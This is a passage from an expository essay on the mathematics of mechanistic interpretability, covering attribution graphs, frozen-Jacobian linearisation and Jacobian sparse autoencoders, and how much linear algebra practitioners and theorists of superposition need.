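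One can learn a separate correction for each component over many prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models, without any real patching on the new prompts. This is encouraging because second-order correction helped least on factual recall, although the two papers measure error differently. But for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured mainly where the estimates were large, and the errors there weren't typical of the component's average error. Anyone who uses such a correction should first check it on a few new prompts.

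### Making the model linear first

All these methods differentiate the original model and then try to correct the result. The alternative is to replace or freeze the nonlinear parts, so that the derivative is exact for the resulting model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how features on one prompt lead to other features and finally to an output.

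They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates all the MLPs at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, add a constant error term wherever it falls short, and hold the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation steps at the values they had in the original model. The result reproduces every activation on that prompt exactly, and the input to each feature's threshold is now a linear function of the earlier features. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

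$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^\top J_\ell\, v_{s,\ell} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $v_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the vector $t$ reads with, and $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the layer of $t$ with all nonlinear parts frozen. The incoming edges of $t$, including those from error terms and token embeddings, sum exactly to the input of $t$.

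In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to a feature for saying "DAG". Anthropic released tools for making such graphs from open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations published replications and extensions on the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

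### What freezing hides

An attention head with OV matrix $V$ adds $A_{ij} V x_j$ to position $i$. A small change in the residual stream affects this in two ways, since it can alter the vector $Vx_j$ or the weight $A_{ij}$:

$$A_{ij}\, V\, \delta x_j + \delta A_{ij}\, V x_j .$$

Freezing the attention weights drops the second part. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. If the only hard part of a task is choosing the right position, the graph could omit that part. AtP\* recomputes the omitted part exactly.

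A feature that makes the residual stream vector longer shrinks the contribution of every other feature after normalisation. The graph has no edge for this interaction either, because the normalisation is frozen.

The transcoder adds errors of its own. Without the error terms and the freezing, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident. The transcoder can also produce a shorter path than the one in the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers in the original model, but a cross-layer feature writes to all those layers at once, so the graph omits this chain of interactions.

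Intervention experiments partly support attribution graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original and the linearised model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with every further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Attribution graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about short stretches of a circuit, but each long path needs to be tested separately.

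### An exact linear map for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes more and replaces nothing. Besides attention weights and normalisation, he freezes the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. The final output vector for a prompt is then a sum of matrices times the input embeddings,

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i ,$$

with a relative error of about one in a million. It works on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

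The frozen matrices reproduce the model's output exactly, but they can mislead about how that output would respond to a change in the input. For example, in a neuron with the swish function $t \cdot \text{sigmoid}(t)$, freezing the sigmoid at $t = 2$ gives a slope of 0.88 and the correct output, 1.76. If $t$ rises to 3, the output rises by 1.10. The true derivative predicts a rise of 1.09, while the frozen slope predicts only 0.88. Golden says that the match holds only at the input itself and not in its neighbourhood.

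The small error isn't evidence for the method, because many matrices reproduce a given output. For a single input vector $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ reproduces $y$ exactly but contains no information about how the model computed it. We therefore need other evidence that the frozen matrices are informative. Golden finds that a few singular vectors account for most of each matrix, and that for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" these vectors correspond to words about bridges and the area around San Francisco.

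### Training for a sparse Jacobian

Even a simple Jacobian can have too many entries to read, and attribution graphs still contain tens of thousands of edges after pruning. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, make sparse connections part of the training objective. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. To the two reconstruction errors they add the penalty

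$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$.

With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, these Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But each SAE keeps $k = 32$ latents active per token, so at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the Jacobians that works for the MLPs of GPT-2-style models. Training the pair of SAEs takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

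At a moderate penalty, the Jacobians became much sparser with only slightly worse reconstruction, and the latents were about as easy to describe as before. The same training on a model with random weights gave much denser Jacobians, which suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned and not just the penalty.

A zero in the Jacobian doesn't prove that two latents are unconnected. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ has zero derivative at $a = 0$ but increases once $a$ exceeds 1. Farnik and colleagues therefore tested a larger change by lowering input latents, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. The Jacobian predicted the size of the response almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Many of these pairs could have had almost no response, since the training pushes most entries towards zero. Breaking the result down by entry size would show whether the Jacobian predicts the strong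 connections, which people would want to interpret, equally well. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, so it can't yet trace a computation through attention or across layers.

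## How much linear algebra theorists and practitioners use

Someone who has the code for a Jacobian SAE can train one without deriving the formula that makes its penalty practical to compute. For most interpretability methods, a few people work out the mathematics and many more use the result. How much mathematics a newcomer should learn depends on which of these jobs they want, and training programmes already have very different requirements for the two.

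### What study guides and courses ask for

In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith treat four ideas from linear algebra as core: what a basis is, how to change it, that a vector space needn't have a preferred basis, and that a matrix is a linear map. They list the SVD, eigenvectors and orthogonal matrices as bonus items, and also include basic probability, gradients and the chain rule. Nanda and Smith think people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need.

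ARENA, a bootcamp in London that trains engineers for AI safety work, asks applicants to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. The preparatory exercises for its autumn 2026 course take about eight hours and also cover programming tools. Applicants take a coding assessment but no separate maths test. In an older version of its materials, ARENA recommended the exercises on superposition to "theorists / mathematicians" and the ones on finding a circuit in GPT-2 to experimentalists. HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese study guide based on ARENA's prerequisites, adds rank, trace, determinant and transpose to the essentials. It lists the SVD and eigenvectors as important topics that students don't need to be fluent in.

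Common advice is to spend at most a month on the basics, start small research projects right away, and return to the mathematics when a project requires it.

The core list is short, but it explains a lot. For example, someone who understands a change of basis can work out why an SAE has two vectors for each latent. One of the bonus items arguably belongs in the core too, because practitioners routinely compare latents by cosine. Nanda and Smith ask how a change to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis, and the answer determines when a cosine is meaningful. Rotating the *cat* and *happy* directions of the opening example leaves them 53 degrees apart, but stretching the first axis by a factor of 10 leaves them less than 8 degrees apart.

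Programmes for theorists put more weight on maths than ARENA does. MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in Berkeley, has a theory track that includes interpretability theory. It looks for "serious mathematical maturity" and fluency with proofs or another kind of formal reasoning. Some of the mentors come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of what networks do. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page lists a background in maths, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate as essential, and experience of running experiments on small networks as optional. ARENA's main technical requirement is strong coding, and applicants need only some maths.

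### What the theorems needed

The published theorems use less advanced linear algebra than one might expect. Most of it is undergraduate material, and the harder steps tend to come from probability and combinatorics:

| Result | Linear algebra | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Width needed for linear reading (Garg and colleagues) | Rank of matrices close to the identity | Turán's theorem on graphs |
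| ReLU decoder on random inputs (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Tight frames, coherence | Bernstein's inequality, union bound |
| ReLU decoder on every sparse input (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Gram matrix | Sign patterns in equiangular tight frames |
| Uniqueness of the atomic dictionary (Peng and colleagues) | Linear independence | Hall's matching theorem |
| Shapes that groups of features form (Ivanov and colleagues) | Eigenspaces | Association schemes |
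| Uniqueness of a CP decomposition | Kruskal rank | Kruskal's theorem on tensors |
| Distance from the interference floor (Borobia and colleagues) | Trace, Cauchy–Schwarz | None |

The choice of inequality can determine whether a proof works. For random inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues had to show that the interference on a feature rarely differs from its average by more than $1/2$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term in the sum, so its bound doesn't improve as features become rarer. For a tight frame of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it bounds the chance of such an error on one feature by 1.9, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of each term, which shrinks as features become rarer. With an average of 20 active features and a coherence of $1/64$, it bounds the chance by about one in nine million. A union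 bound then bounds the chance of an error on any of the features by 0.7%.

Peng and colleagues had to show that a rival dictionary with fewer than twice as many active entries can't be smaller than the atomic one. Their proof links each atomic direction to every rival direction that helps rebuild it. If each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival direction linked to it, the rival dictionary is at least as large. By Hall's theorem, this is possible exactly when every group of atomic directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as the group has members. Linear algebra proves this for small groups, because ten independent vectors can't all be combinations of the same nine. Large groups of atomic directions aren't independent, so for those they proved what seems to be a new condition in combinatorics.

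For equiangular tight frames, the difficulty was the signs of the overlaps. All the overlaps have the same size, but the limit of the ReLU decoder also depends on how many are negative. In a simplex of 26 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap is $-1/25$, and the decoder works with up to 25 active features. If the signs were balanced, overlaps of the same size would allow only 12. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that in frames with more than $d+1$ vectors, at most one direction has overlaps of predominantly one sign, and the exact limit for those frames depends on this result.

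Association schemes sort pairs of objects into classes whose matrices share the same eigenvectors. In a simplex with $n$ corners, all pairs of different corners belong to one class. The Gram matrix then sends the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ to zero and multiplies everything orthogonal to it by $n/(n-1)$, which is $3/2$ for the triangle. The triangle is easy to check by hand, but association schemes are more helpful for a shape like the pentagon, where neighbouring and non-neighbouring corners form separate classes.

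The easiest proof in the table may also be the most useful. Borobia and colleagues use a few lines of Cauchy–Schwarz to show that the distance from the interference floor measures how uneven the leverages are. They claim no novelty for the mathematics, and they trace their formula for the best probe to a 1969 signal-processing method. But the calculation needs only the decoder matrix, so anyone can run it on a released SAE in seconds. Cauchy–Schwarz also gives the total-overlap bound and the limit on the sum of the capacities, which makes it the best inequality for a newcomer to learn first.

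### Using, judging and proving

One can use a method, judge a theoretical claim or prove a new one, and each requires different mathematics:

| Level | Concepts | A question to test oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Using a method | Inner products, projections, bases, changes of basis, matrices as linear maps, rank, gradients | Which vector steers the model, and which one measures the feature? |
| Judging a claim | Gram matrices, eigenvalues, SVD, Cauchy–Schwarz, the standard deviation of a sum, the union bound | How would random directions score? |
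| Proving a new claim | Concentration inequalities, restricted isometry, frame theory, graph theory, tensor rank | Which step of the proof fails without this assumption? |

Apart from their bonus items, the guides for practitioners cover only the first level, and the theory programmes select for the third. Judging claims gets less attention, although anyone who reads the literature has to do it.

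Applying these theorems often requires noticing which inputs they cover. The linear probes of Garg and colleagues, which need a width of order $k^2 \ln n$, work on every input with $k$ active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of order $k \ln n$ is enough for accurate readings on any one fixed set of active features, with high probability. With 100 active features, this width is smaller by a factor of 100. If random directions fail for each set with a probability of 1%, they fail on average on 1% of all sets, which is acceptable in a network that tolerates occasional errors. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in this setting. A reader who knew only the first theorem could easily conclude wrongly that a layer is too narrow for its features.

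The scale of the probes also needs checking. In the triangle, shrinking one probe to a tenth of its length and the other two to a twentieth cuts the largest overlap from $1/2$ to $1/20$. This appears to beat the Welch bound by a factor of ten, but only because shrinking the probes also shrinks the signal. Borobia and colleagues give this example and report that gradient descent reduces overlap in the same way unless the setup prevents it.

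Some of the theory needs only simple arithmetic. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how to estimate, from a table of overlaps, the number of active features that a ReLU decoder can always handle. For each feature, assuming unit directions, they sort the sizes of its overlaps from largest to smallest, count how many can be added while the total stays below 1, and add one to the count. The smallest result across all features is an upper limit on the number the decoder can always handle, and half of it, rounded down, is always safe. In the regular pentagon, the two largest overlaps are both 0.81 in size, so only one fits below 1. The upper limit is therefore 2 and the safe number is 1, which is also the true answer. The calculation takes no knowledge of frame theory, although proving the result for a particular family of frames does.

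### Four mistakes

The case for learning more than the minimum rests on mistakes like these:

1. Feature directions with nearly the smallest possible overlap look like the product of efficient training, but Borobia and colleagues found that random directions do just as well.
2. A weak linear probe looks like evidence that a feature is absent, but a ReLU decoder can recover features that no linear probe reads well, as Shi and colleagues show.
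3. The singular vectors of a weight matrix look like its mechanisms, but the SVD makes them orthogonal whether or not the mechanisms are.
4. A lower loss than the obvious solution looks like computation in superposition, but in one network Bhagat and colleagues traced it to a linear mixing term.

The middle level is enough to catch the first three mistakes. Catching the first requires Cauchy–Schwarz and a random matrix for comparison, the second a short variance calculation, and the third a two-by-two example. So these mistakes justify learning to judge claims much more than they justify everyone learning to prove them.

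The fourth is mostly a success for experiments, since Bhagat and colleagues found the cause by retraining without the mixing term. Theory became more useful in the follow-up, where Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared their trained network's sparse code with one that Hänni and colleagues had designed on paper. They call the match suggestive rather than exact, because the design computes ANDs and the network computes ReLUs.

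The list is also one-sided, since it includes only mistakes that show the value of theory. Experiments have exposed many others. For example, researchers had to train SAEs to discover that an SAE whose directions stay close to random ones passes many of the usual evaluations.

### Experiments first or theory first

There is a strong case for sending most newcomers straight to experiments. According to HDU CS Wiki, machine learning researchers often get better results by experimenting and only later find the theory that explains them. For example, researchers were using SAEs on language models before anyone had proved much about which features SAEs recover.

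Theorems also rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real model. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of feature directions. The random-input theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues assumes that features are either 0 or 1 and occur independently. Prieto and colleagues found useful interference between correlated features, which shows how much the independence assumption can matter. Someone who plotted how a model represents the months of the year might have noticed this interference sooner than someone who had spent a year studying the independent case.

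A practitioner can also work with mathematicians. Michael Ivanitskiy wrote *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* with three mathematicians at other institutions. The theorem about signs may interest frame theorists for its own sake, so such a collaboration can benefit both sides. But the practitioner still needs to understand the result. To get something they could prove, the four replaced the squared error of the original toy model with the question of which features are on, and they restricted the features to 0 and 1. They argue that this captures part of the essence of superposition. Judging whether it captures the part that matters for a given model requires someone who knows the model and can also read the theorem.

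MATS takes the opposite view in its theory track, which assumes that scaling up current empirical methods won't settle some of the hardest problems in alignment. In interpretability, a more modest argument for theory is that it can help experimenters decide what to look for. Contrary to the usual view, Peng and colleagues predicted from their theorems that broad features lost to splitting should return in still larger SAEs, and they found cases where this happened. In networks of three widths, Borobia and colleagues measured how many features can be active before linear detection must fail. They used the trend to predict a limit of 10.79 for a width of 400, and recorded the prediction before training the wider networks. The measured value was 10.51. Although this was an extrapolation on a toy task, the result could have contradicted the prediction.

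Starting with experiments seems the right default for people who want to do interpretability research, provided they learn the middle level of mathematics along the way. An ordinary undergraduate course in linear algebra and another in probability cover nearly all of that level. Starting with the tools for proving theorems makes sense for the few who want to prove them, but they also need to know which assumptions are worth making.

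### When AI systems prove the theorems

AI systems now prove research-level theorems, which changes the skills a theorist needs. Proof technique may become the part of this mathematics that people need least. AI systems also write experimental code, so the change doesn't obviously favour experiments over theory.

A claim has to be stated formally before anyone can prove it. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work, and ARC prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. One MATS mentor, who works on the foundations of trust between humans and AI systems, warns that an applicant with great mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. The same concern applies to theorems that an AI system produces on request.

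Computer-checked proofs don't remove this concern either. The proofs by Peng and colleagues guarantee that the conclusions follow from the postulate. Whether a language model's activations satisfy the postulate is an empirical question, so the researchers also trained SAEs. All four mistakes above were wrong conclusions about what a measurement meant, which a proof checker would not have caught. If theorems become easy to produce, researchers will have many more to interpret, so the ability to judge a claim should become more valuable.

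AI provers could also make the middle level more powerful. Some of ARC's projects consist of finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms, and a practitioner with a precise conjecture may soon be able to get a proof or a counterexample without a mathematician co-author. The hard part will be making the conjecture precise. Suppose someone asks for a proof that 4,096 dimensions can hold a million features with 100 active at once. The width is easily large enough if "hold" means that different inputs give different activation vectors, but it may be far too small if linear probes have to read every feature on every input.
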